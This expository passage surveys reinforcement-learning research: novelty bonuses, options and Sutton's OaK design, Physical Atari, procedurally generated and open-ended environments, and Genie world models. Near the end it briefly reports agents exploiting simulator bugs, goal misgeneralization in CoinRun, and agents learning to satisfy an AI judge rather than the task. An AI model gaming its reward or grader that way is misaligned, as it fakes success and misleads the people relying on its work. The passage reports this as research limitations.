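The pretrained agent's column depends heavily on its harness. *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (2026) describes a robot system that uses OpenAI's Astra model for planning. Astra gives one instruction at a time, a separate robot model carries it out, and a monitor confirms when it is done. Astra has no memory between calls, so each request has to include the current camera image, the image from the start of the task, earlier frames that may show objects now out of sight, and a written list of the steps so far. The list records repeated actions separately so that Astra can count them. Nine tasks also come with a demonstration video, and four with a dense record of what the robot has done. The researchers chose which history to send for each task, whereas the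 traveller in the strange city decides unaided what to remember.

### Exploring when reward is rare

DQN's form of curiosity is to make one random move in ten. That is enough for games that give points often, but DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground temple. The first points come from a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to the key. A player who misses a jump loses a life. If the route took 20 decisions and a random player got each one right half the time, the player would reach the key about once in a million attempts.

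Designers can give an agent a reason to explore before it has earned any points by adding a bonus for novelty to the reward:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}$$

N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s, and β sets the strength of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 the first time the agent is in a situation, 0.1 the hundredth time and 0.01 the ten-thousandth time. Because the bonus shrinks with each visit, the agent keeps moving toward less familiar situations.

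Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so a plain count would hardly ever rise above 1. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Marc Bellemare and colleagues trained a model to estimate how probable each screen was. They derived an approximate count from how much that probability rose after training the model on the screen once more. After 50 million frames, DQN with this bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with two for DQN without it.

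Yuri Burda and colleagues replaced the count with a prediction error in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). One network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to predict the first one's output on every screen the agent sees. The bonus is the prediction error, which is small for familiar screens and large for new ones. After about two billion frames, or roughly a year of non-stop play, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for DeepMind's human tester.

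Both methods rely on new things being worth seeing, which isn't always true. A television showing static never shows the same picture twice, so an agent with a bonus for new pictures might watch it forever. Burda and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Once their agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it sometimes kept jumping back and forth over a skull, probably because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience.

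Badia and colleagues' Agent57 has 32 policies that differ in how much they explore. Each has its own discount factor γ and its own weight β on a bonus for novelty. At one end, a policy with β = 0 and γ = 0.9999 is rewarded only for points and looks about 10,000 decisions ahead. At the other, a policy with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99 is also strongly rewarded for novelty and looks about 100 decisions ahead. The bonus depends on whether the agent has already been in a similar situation in the current game and on how familiar the situation is from all its training. Before each game, a "meta-controller" picks a policy, favouring those that have scored well recently and occasionally retrying the others.

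This range addresses two difficulties. According to MIT Technology Review, an agent has to try many strategies before one works in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, while in Solaris and Skiing the reward comes long after the moves that earned it. The bonus helps with the first two games, and the long horizon helps with the other two. Agent57 averaged about 9,350 points on Montezuma's Revenge. But it needed about 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to outscore the human tester on Skiing, the last game where it did so.

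Go-Explore, from Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber (2019), starts from a flaw in novelty bonuses. An agent may use up the bonus in a corridor, get drawn away elsewhere, and then have nothing to lead it back to the unexplored far end. Random moves on the way back may also kill it before it gets there. Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of places and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has seldom picked.
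2. It returns there exactly, by reloading a saved state of the game.
3. It plays up to 100 mostly random moves.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, along with the route, and replaces an old route if the new one is shorter or scores more.

The program treats screens as the same place if they look identical after it shrinks them to 11 by 8 blocks in eight shades of grey. The first phase uses no neural network. In the second phase, a network learns to follow the best route despite random disturbances. It starts near the end of the route, and the starting point moves back as it improves.

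Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers defined places by the character's position, the room and the keys it held, the average rose to more than 650,000, and the best run reached almost 18 million, beating the human record of 1.2 million. Knowledge of the game therefore accounts for much of the highest score. The method also relied on returning to saved states, which is possible in an emulator but not in the physical world. A 2021 version instead trained a policy to travel back to the chosen place, and it still far outscored earlier agents.

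None of these methods gives an agent the idea, which people and pretrained models start with, that a key might open a door.

### Actions that last many steps

All of these explorers still choose one joystick movement at a time. The traveller plans in larger units, such as "walk to the station", and works out the footsteps along the way. In 1999, Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave reinforcement learning a formal version of such units, called options. An option has three components:

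- a set of situations in which it can start
- a policy to follow while it runs
- a termination condition, which gives the chance of stopping in each situation.

The option "take the lift" can start in front of the lift doors. Its policy is to press the button, get in, choose a floor and wait, and it ends when the doors open on the right floor. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) uses the same three components for a robot's subgoals and adds a fourth, which translates the robot's situation into a compact description for the planner. In his more recent work, Sutton usually leaves out the starting condition and defines an option as a policy plus a termination condition.

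To plan with an option, an agent needs a model that predicts where the option will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect on the way. The Bellman equation then works much as before, except that each choice can cover k steps:

$$Q^*(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q^*(s_k,o') \,\right]$$

Suppose an agent gets 100 points for leaving a building and nothing for anything else, with γ = 0.99. It can fetch a key in 10 steps and then leave by the front door in another 15, or it can leave by an unlocked back door in 40. Once the agent has the key, leaving by the front door is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁴, or 86.9. Fetching the key earns no points, but it puts the agent in that position after 10 steps, so it is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 86.9, or 78.6. Leaving by the back door is worth 100 × 0.99³⁹, or 67.6, so the agent should fetch the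 key.

This plan took three predictions. A planner choosing one of four directions at each step would face about a million billion possible sequences of 25 steps. But an agent that plans only with its options can't consider anything they leave out. Without a "fetch the key" option, this one would have walked to the back door. In most early work, people wrote the options by hand or chose the subgoals, so this part of the agent also belongs in the "supplied" column.

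### The OaK architecture

Sutton's OaK ("Options and Knowledge") is a proposed agent that creates its own options. The knowledge is what the agent learns about where its options lead. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk he gave that August, lists three special features: every component learns continually, every weight has its own learning rate, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in a five-step cycle.

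The design grew out of *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), which laid out twelve steps over five to ten years. Oak is the eleventh. The plan starts from the common model but gives the agent several policies and value functions instead of one of each, so that it can learn to pursue things other than reward. Perception, policy and value function run at every time step, while planning runs in the background whenever there is time. The policy can make a holding move until the plan is ready, as a chess player might. The agent has no separate training period.

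**Continual learning in every component.** Sutton wants the agent to learn from events as they happen, without relying on a large store of old ones. Without DQN's replay memory, updates from single steps are erratic, and one big surprise can throw a network far off course. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) examines a remedy by Elsayed and colleagues, which caps the learning rate α:

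$$\alpha \leftarrow \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta|,1)\,\lVert z\rVert_1}\right)$$

Here δ is the error in the agent's prediction, z is a fading record of which weights have recently affected its predictions, and κ is a constant. With κ = 2 and a total of 10 for z, an error of 1 caps the learning rate at 0.05 and an error of 5 caps it at 0.01. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets how much the output should change, then finds the learning rate that produces that change. The resulting agents often perform about as well as agents that learn from stored experience.

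**A learning rate for each weight.** In the simplest case, where a prediction y is a weighted sum of inputs x, the Alberta Plan's learning rule is:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,(y^* - y)\,x_i$$

The correct answer is y\*, and each weight has its own learning rate α. Suppose a program predicts taxi fares from the distance and the colour of the car. With a single rate, every wrong prediction also disturbs the weight for colour, even though colour doesn't affect the fare. Separate rates let the program learn quickly about distance and almost ignore colour.

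The agent has to find these rates itself. IDBD, an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992, does this by adjusting the logarithm of each rate:

$$\log \alpha_i \leftarrow \log \alpha_i + \theta\,(y^* - y)\,x_i\,h_i$$

In this rule, h is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and θ is a small constant. If the latest error pushes the weight in the same direction as before, the earlier changes were too small, so the rate rises. If it pushes the other way, the rate falls. For example, if θ is 0.1 and h is +0.5, a new push of +2 raises the rate by about 10%, and a push of −2 lowers it by about 10%. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) found in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* that IDBD consistently improved the rates on simple problems, while Adam and RMSProp, two common methods for training neural networks, did not.

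In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure combines tiny learning rates for most weights with a steady supply of new units, as in continual backpropagation. The two-weight network that forgot task A while learning task B shows why he needs both. A tiny rate on the first weight would protect A but prevent the network from learning B. A new unit that responds only to B's inputs could take a weight of −1, which would correct the answer to B without changing the answer to A.

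**From features to plans.** The third part creates the options. Applied to a game like Montezuma's Revenge, the cycle might go as follows:

1. Feature construction: the agent combines existing features into new ones, such as "holding a key", and ranks them by usefulness.
2. Subtask: for each of the best features, the agent sets itself the problem of reaching a situation where that feature is strong.
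3. Option: it learns a policy and a stopping rule that solve the subtask.
4. Model: it learns where the option ends and what reward it collects on the way.
5. Planning: it uses the model to improve its main policy.

An agent learning a subtask still counts the ordinary reward. For example, the agent might give itself a bonus of 10 for getting the key. A direct path through a fire loses 8 points of reward, and a detour loses 2. If the agent counted only the bonus, it would learn to run through the fire. When it also counts the reward, it gets a total of 2 for the fire and 8 for the detour, so it learns the detour.

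Full Oak adds feedback to this cycle. The agent tracks how useful each feature, subtask, option and model has been. If a model never helps with planning, the agent deletes it along with its option and subtask, then tries a new feature. New features can build on old options, so an agent playing a game might go from "holding a key" to "door open" to "in the next room". The agent can also combine options, much as a pianist plays several keys to make a chord.

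### What works so far

| Part of OaK | State of the algorithms |
|---|---|
| Values and policies, learned one step at a time | work on many simulated tasks |
| A learning rate for each weight | works on simple problems |
| New features | random new units help, but no general method exists |
| Subtasks and options | work in small grid worlds |
| Models of options | clear in principle, little tested |
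| Planning with those models | works in small grid worlds |
| Judging and replacing parts | described only in outline |

The design is weakest in the parts that make it distinctive. Sutton and colleagues said they understood perception least, and they didn't know how to plan well in general with approximate models and long actions. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrated the steps from subtask to planning in grid worlds of two and four rooms, and the benefits held up with several options and some randomness. But the researchers supplied the features and ran the steps one after another, whereas in OaK everything must run at once.

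MuZero and EfficientZero learn a model and then plan with it, so Sutton overstates the gap when he says on the podcast that the field has no instances of this. His own 2022 paper cites MuZero as a sign that learned models were becoming effective. Javed immediately narrows the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered itself, which is much closer to the truth, since MuZero still searches one move at a time.

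In July 2026, Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab, a company that aims to build such agents. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that both had left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the games programmer John Carmack. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as saying that current deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas". The lab eventually aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed concedes that current technology can't do this, because just storing the weights would probably take more power than that.

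Oak Lab has so far published only its aims. The evidence for them comes from its founders' earlier papers, such as those on continual backpropagation and learning rates. Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than current ones at first, which he thinks explains why large companies won't pursue them. He may be right, but his prediction also means that poor early results would be only weak evidence against the idea.

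### Agents with bodies

A simulated game pauses until the agent acts, provides a perfect image and restarts whenever the agent dies. An agent with a physical body has none of these conveniences. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning without the first two, using a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films the game on a small screen. The reward also comes through the camera, as square patterns displayed beside the game.

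The system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to something on the screen, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. This is similar to a person's reaction time, and at 60 frames a second the game advances about ten frames in that time. The agent therefore acts first and learns afterwards, while the game continues. Its network also receives a running summary of its recent actions, some of which may not yet have taken effect.

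The agent learned all six games the team tried, in runs of about five and a half hours. The experiments took 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. Before that, screws had come loose, plastic gears had worn out, and jerky movements had ruined the joystick. The team replaced the gears with metal ones, smoothed the movements, and added a reflex that briefly cuts a motor's power when its current rises too high.

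Javed and colleagues then moved trained policies to a second robot of identical design. The policies did worse on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. The HackAtari tests showed the same kind of brittleness, but here nobody had changed the game. In a further test on two games, the agent kept learning on the new robot and improved. They take this as evidence that robots need to adapt to their own bodies. The evidence is good for agents trained for six hours on one machine, but an agent that had practised on many slightly different robots might have coped with the move.

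OpenAI tried that kind of variety in simulation in 2019. It trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated experience, while varying conditions such as friction and the size of the cube. The real hand could then solve the cube, but it succeeded on only one in five of the hardest scrambles.

In Physical Atari, a finished game still restarts by itself, but a robot that falls over isn't reset automatically. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) put the Dreamer algorithm on a four-legged robot and let it learn without anyone setting it back on its feet. The robot started on its back, and within an hour it had learned to roll over, stand up and walk. When the researchers began pushing it, it adapted in about ten minutes. Its learned world model helped because the robot could practise inside it, where falls don't break anything. A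 walking robot can recover from almost every failure, but a robot that drops and breaks a glass can't practise picking it up again.

### One design or added parts

The results so far favour adding parts to a pretrained model. With a harness that provides memory and a computer that runs code, such models have nearly every part listed in the table above, and they have learned to play unfamiliar games, prove theorems and do office work. No agent built on OaK exists yet. The pretrained agent's parts are crude, but they work together well enough that improving one often improves the whole agent.

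Sutton argues that the parts depend on one another. Good perception keeps the information that planning will need, and the options the agent has learned determine which plans are possible. If designers choose what the model remembers, as in the RoboMME system, the agent can't discover that it should have remembered something else. The harness that erased a model's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 is an example, but OpenAI needed to change only two settings, which suggests that a poor fit between parts may be easy to fix.

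The podcast's hosts press Sutton and Javed on human knowledge. One host points out that squirrels are superb at jumping between trees, but people learn to prove theorems at school. Sutton replies that school accounts for a tiny fraction of what anyone learns, since nobody can tell a child how to move each muscle. Javed accepts that an agent should also learn from human culture, as part of its experience. The hosts also raise self-driving cars, which some companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answers that engineers had to notice each difference between the simulator and the road and correct it by hand, whereas an agent with its own model could make the corrections itself.

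The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Javed doesn't object to any amount of pretraining, as long as learning continues afterwards. He doubts that the new algorithms would work on an existing model, because its weights never acquired their own learning rates. He would instead use those algorithms to train a new large model from scratch, so that it also learned how to learn. That would make OaK partly a proposal for how to pretrain. Testing it would be expensive, and the evidence for per-weight learning rates still comes from problems far smaller than training a language model.

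The Alberta Plan acknowledges that nobody can build a complete agent before its parts work, or know which parts it needs before building one. Pretrained agents get around this problem because they already do useful work, and engineers can learn from their failures what to add next. Notes and tools can make up for a poor memory or slow arithmetic. When the gripper on Astra's robot wears down and every instructed movement starts to miss by a centimetre, it is harder to see what engineers could add other than a way for the robot to keep learning.

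## Learning in environments that keep changing

When a robot's gripper wears down, the robot faces a new problem that nobody had to design. Most training environments never produce new problems. Pong, for example, is the same game after 200 million frames as it was at the start, so an agent that plays it perfectly has nothing left to learn there.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes et al., 2019) illustrates the limit of learning in a fixed environment with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a learner who has found it has nothing more to learn from the game. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has challenged people for thousands of years.

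The limit matters a great deal if general intelligence means doing well in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter define it. Someone then has to keep making new environments, which Leibo and colleagues compare to designing video games. They call this bottleneck the "problem problem".

A fixed environment can still be large. Chess has kept its rules for centuries, and players still have more to learn about it. If the big world hypothesis is right, no agent could ever learn everything about the physical world. But agents can learn everything there is to learn in most of the environments researchers train them in.

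### More levels of the same game

The easiest way to vary a game is to have a program build its levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. The program builds each level from a number, so the researchers could choose exactly how many levels an agent practised on.

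They trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, always for 256 million steps. Then they tested each agent on levels it had never met. They did the same with random mazes, in which the agent sees only the squares around it and has to remember where it has been. The scores below are out of 100:

| Levels in training | CoinRun, practised levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, practised | Mazes, new |
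|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 98 | 85 | 92 | 68 |
| 4,000 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 78 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 87 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99 | 99 |
| unlimited | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 |

After training on 100 levels, the CoinRun agent solved almost all of them but failed about a third of new ones, a weakness that was not visible in its training score. Performance also depended on the type of network. A smaller one solved only 88% of new levels after training on 16,000.

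*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that agents trained with methods like PPO on the standard 200 or 500 levels still do significantly worse on new levels than on training levels in all 16 games.

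One Procgen experiment copied the way Atari games work, with levels in a fixed order, every attempt starting at level one, and a failure ending the attempt. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most of the games, but testing them with the levels shuffled showed that they had learned almost nothing that carried over. Agents with high Atari scores could have the same weakness.

Variety can also make a game easier to learn in the first place. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised the score on the training levels as well. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a rough curriculum. When they picked one hard level from each of eight games and trained PPO on that level alone, it scored zero after 200 million steps.

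All this variety stays inside one game, though. An agent that has mastered unlimited CoinRun can play CoinRun.

### Opponents as a source of new tasks

Leibo and colleagues point to evolution as a process that keeps producing new problems without a designer. Early photosynthesising organisms filled the air with oxygen, and many later species evolved to depend on it. Each species' adaptations change the environment for the others. Similarly, when one player in a competitive game finds a better strategy, the best reply changes and the other player has something new to learn. The paper calls such a self-generated series of challenges an "autocurriculum".

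In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of agents play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward while they were out of sight, and the seekers earned it when they could see a hider. Neither team earned reward for using objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps out of reach. The seekers then found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

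Competition doesn't always produce new strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of players can drift from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever, and Leibo and colleagues warn that learning agents can cycle in the same way. Forgetting makes this worse, because an agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy allows that strategy to return. Successful programs therefore usually train against many earlier versions of themselves as well as the latest one. Even so, an agent only learns to handle the strategies its opponents happen to try. KataGo was still vulnerable to the ring attack after playing tens of millions of games against itself.

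### Designers that maximise regret

Another option is to train a second system to design the tasks. For example, it might place the walls in a grid where the learner has to reach a goal. If it places them at random, they almost never form a proper maze. If it is rewarded whenever the learner fails, it soon starts sealing off the goal completely, and the learner learns nothing.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, reward the designer for regret instead, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the learner actually gets. Nobody knows the best achievable return in a freshly made maze, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent that plays the same mazes:

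$$\text{Regret}^{\theta} = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here θ is the layout, U is the discounted return, π^P is the learner and π^A is the second agent. The learner trains to minimize the regret, while the designer and the second agent train to maximize it.

Say that reaching the goal is worth less the longer it takes, and that the designer is choosing between four layouts:

| Layout | Second agent's return | Learner's return | Regret |
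|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Wall with one gap | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Long maze | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer gets the highest reward from the wall with one gap, the easiest layout that the second agent can manage and the learner can't. Once the learner scores 0.80 there, the regret drops to 0.05 and the long maze becomes the better choice. The difficulty rises with the learner's ability without anyone having to set a schedule.

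If training settles at a point where neither side can gain by changing, the learner's policy provably has the smallest possible worst-case regret. If every outcome is also clearly a success or a failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the learner's policy will too. However, training with several agents may never settle. Also, if neither agent can solve a solvable maze, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for a maze with a sealed goal.

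Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on mazes that a person had designed to be difficult. The PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained on mazes generated only to make them fail solved these in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random walls solved neither. Training based on regret clearly worked better, but the PAIRED agents still failed most of the time. Only the walls, goals and starting points varied, and people had chosen the task of finding a way through a grid.

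### XLand

DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D world described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), varied far more. A program generates the landscape, the starting positions of the objects and the goals of up to three players. A goal combines simple relations such as being near, seeing or holding something, as in "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent". The team calculated that about 200 such relations allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

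Each game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and the agent earns a point for every step in which its goal is met. It sees the world in first person and receives a description of its own goal, but it is not shown the other players' goals or its own points. It has to work out from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

Most random combinations of world, game and opponents would be useless for training at any given moment. So before using a task, the system runs the agent on it ten times, and a player that acts at random another ten times, and applies three tests:

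- The agent must not already be good at the task. One possible setting rejects it if the agent gets more than 450 points in any of the ten runs.
- The agent must reliably beat random play, for example by more than 2 points in all ten runs. This removes tasks that are still too hard.
- Random play must score badly, for example below 5 points on average.

A task would pass if the agent got between 20 and 60 points and random play got none. These thresholds also changed during training. The team trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and occasionally replaced a weaker agent with a slightly altered copy of a stronger one.

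Training ran through five generations, with the best agent from each helping to teach the next. In the first two, the agents earned reward for achieving a goal and then for undoing it. This got them to move things around, whereas an agent that only collects points has little reason to touch anything once it is scoring.

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), agents in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds in 200 billion steps, or roughly 845 years of play at normal speed. The final agent scored at least one point in every test task in which a person could have scored, which is a low bar. Its median score was 112% of a reference level that the team had estimated from other trained agents, which shows progress over those agents but not how close it came to perfect play. On 42 hand-written tasks, it averaged 585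 out of a possible 900.

Task selection had the largest effect of anything tested. Without the task filter, the agent's score on its weaker tasks fell by about 65%.

In one hand-made test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation the training program could never generate. It threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. In another test, it had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping those two away from each other. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute, found the right arrangement, looked at it, and stopped.

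Stooke and colleagues suggest that disturbing its surroundings may be a general habit the agent falls back on when it doesn't know what to do, which is a more cautious reading than calling it problem-solving. DeepMind adds that such behaviour often looks accidental, although it occurs consistently. The habit is still useful, and no Atari agent in the earlier comparisons had one like it.

The agent also improved at games it had never practised. The team took 13 snapshots of it during the last generation and had them play one another at hide and seek, and later snapshots were better at hiding and at seeking. Given 100 million extra steps on a new task, the agent often did well where an agent starting from scratch learned nothing. DeepMind describes this as 30 minutes of training, but the agent gets about five months of play in that time.

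AdA, the agent that works out hidden rules within a few minutes, came from DeepMind's later work in the same kind of world.

### Worlds made from a prompt

The XLand team had to program the physics and every type of object. A learned simulator could remove that work. Dreamer already has one, its world model, but it covers only the environment the agent plays in. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents a model that turns a text description into a world, generated at 24 frames a second, that a person or an agent can move around in.

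Genie 3 generates each frame from the user's actions and up to a minute of earlier frames, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains. It has no map or 3D model of the place it shows, so a tree that goes out of view is still there when the user turns back only because the network generates it again. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports that this works for about a minute before the scene loses its consistency.

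DeepMind wants to train agents in simulated worlds. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports that Parker-Holder hopes for a "Move 37 moment" for agents with bodies. The reasoning is that robots will never have enough real-world data for every situation, so a simulator has to supply the rest.

So far the company has mostly used the worlds for testing. It placed SIMA, its agent for 3D games, in Genie 3 worlds and gave the agent tasks. Genie 3 received SIMA's actions but not the tasks, so it couldn't adjust events to help SIMA succeed. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a newer version of the agent, which is built on the company's Gemini language models and is meant to act as a companion in games as well as follow instructions.

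Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, list sound, better physics and more natural human movement among its improvements. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, mentions an early robotics experiment in which a Gemini model plans a task and sends each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the scene plays. This produces a video of a robot following the plan, which is not yet evidence that a real robot could do it.

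Under "future applications", the same page lists worlds in which agents like SIMA learn new skills. It gives no results for an agent trained in some generated worlds and tested in others. The best measurements of transfer to unseen worlds still come from Procgen, PAIRED and XLand, which all use hand-written simulators.

Two-minute scenes may be long enough for some purposes, since XLand's games lasted no longer than that. But people need seven or eight minutes for a typical ARC-AGI-3 attempt, and a HackAtari agent spent 926 hours on one game, which would fill about 28,000 such scenes.

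### Environments for pretrained agents

Agents that write code or do office work train in software environments. Such an environment usually has a starting state (say, a folder of files), an instruction, some tools, and a verifier, a program that checks the result and gives the reward. The copy of Gmail in which agents learned to create and rename labels is a small example of an office environment.

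For programming, the starting state can be a real project with a bug in it, and the verifier can be the project's own tests. *SWE-smith* (John Yang and colleagues, 2025) produces such tasks in bulk by introducing bugs into working programs and keeping those that make previously passing tests fail. It made 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. An open model with 32 billion weights, trained on a stronger model's successful attempts at these tasks, solved 40% of a standard set of bugs from other projects.

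A model can also write its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model makes up small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The model gets no reward for posing a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a puzzle solved once in eight tries earns 0.875. This resembles PAIRED, except that the model's own occasional successes replace the second agent. The model improved on separate mathematics and coding tests.

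Most environments still need a lot of human work. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* describes how researchers build the environment, write the verifier, define the tasks and decide their order, then repeat much of this for the next ability. This is the "problem problem" in an office setting. Li's company, Induction Labs, has tried letting a model choose what to explore in a computer terminal. The company says the model reached up to five times as many different states as one with a fixed policy.

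Induction Labs then used only this self-made experience to train a world model that predicts how a terminal responds to commands. The company reports that this model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of such predictions. The article reads like promotion, and it doesn't explain how the company counted different states. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a general model, so a specialist's better predictions of terminal output are not very surprising. The test measured only prediction, so it doesn't show whether an agent that practises inside the world model would get better at real work.

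### What generated tasks leave out

An agent learns whatever earns reward in its simulator, even if that means exploiting the simulator's mistakes. The seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game could ride on boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along without touching the floor. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* raises the same concern about learned worlds, where an agent may get very good at problems that don't exist outside the simulation. Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects in Genie 4 can shift or drift over time, so an agent that has to get past a guard might learn to look away until the guard is gone.

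Engineers can vary a simulator's physics so that an agent gains little by exploiting any single error, as OpenAI did for its robot hand, or keep correcting the simulator with real data, as Dreamer does. How accurate the simulator must be also depends on what the agent is meant to learn. A robot learning to pour water needs simulated water that behaves like real water, but an agent learning to investigate unfamiliar places needs many varied places, which don't have to be realistic.

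A large set of training environments can still have little variety. CoinRun has an endless supply of levels, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and agents trained on the original game often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training on more levels of the same kind would not have helped. XLand's 10³⁷ games also vary less than their number suggests, because they all rearrange the same few relations between the same few shapes. ARC-AGI-3's designers used a better measure of variety than the number of games when they asked whether one short program could solve two games at once.

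The hand-made XLand tasks are a partial answer, since some of them could never have come up in training. But results get weaker as the test tasks differ more from the training tasks. Agents score 98 on new levels of CoinRun, while PAIRED agents solve 18% to 40% of trials on difficult mazes drawn by a person. This is a loose comparison, because the studies used different agents and tasks. None of them shows an agent carrying its skill over to a completely different game. Pretrained agents are better placed here, because the same model can train on code, email and mathematics, which differ in more than layout.

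Rewards are also hard to specify. People chose XLand's 200 relations and write most verifiers. Genie's worlds have no score, so something outside them has to decide whether the agent succeeded. A language model could judge a recording, but the agent would then learn to satisfy the judge, which may not be the same as doing the task. Competition requires people to specify the least. In hide-and-seek, rewarding agents for seeing the other team or staying hidden from it was enough for them to learn to build shelters and use ramps. It is much less clear what similarly simple reward would teach an agent to file a tax return.

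Sutton and Javed go further and argue that no simulator can match the world, so they want agents to learn from the world itself. The Physical Atari robots are good evidence for this view, because policies performed worse even when moved to an identical robot, and a simulator is unlikely to match a robot more closely than a second copy does. Learning from the world also solves the "problem problem", the difficulty of supplying agents with new challenges, because the world never stops producing new situations.

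Learning in the real world is slow, however. A robot gets at most 24 hours of experience a day, whereas an XLand agent had 845 years of it in simulation. Hundreds of robots could share what they learn, but they would still break things while learning. Sutton and Javed's argument is compatible with practising in simulation first, as long as learning continues afterwards. The simulator then only has to be good enough to give the agent a start.

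Inaccurate simulation is much less of a problem for an agent that works on a computer. When a coding agent runs a project's tests in training, it uses the same language, files and commands that it will use at work, so little has to be simulated. The training does leave out other people, such as a customer who changes their mind halfway through or a colleague who edits the same file.

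## Whether reward and experience are enough

An agent that learns by acting needs some measure of how well it is doing. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that an agent learning from a single such measure in a rich enough world could develop all the abilities people associate with intelligence. The four researchers, all at DeepMind at the time, include Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

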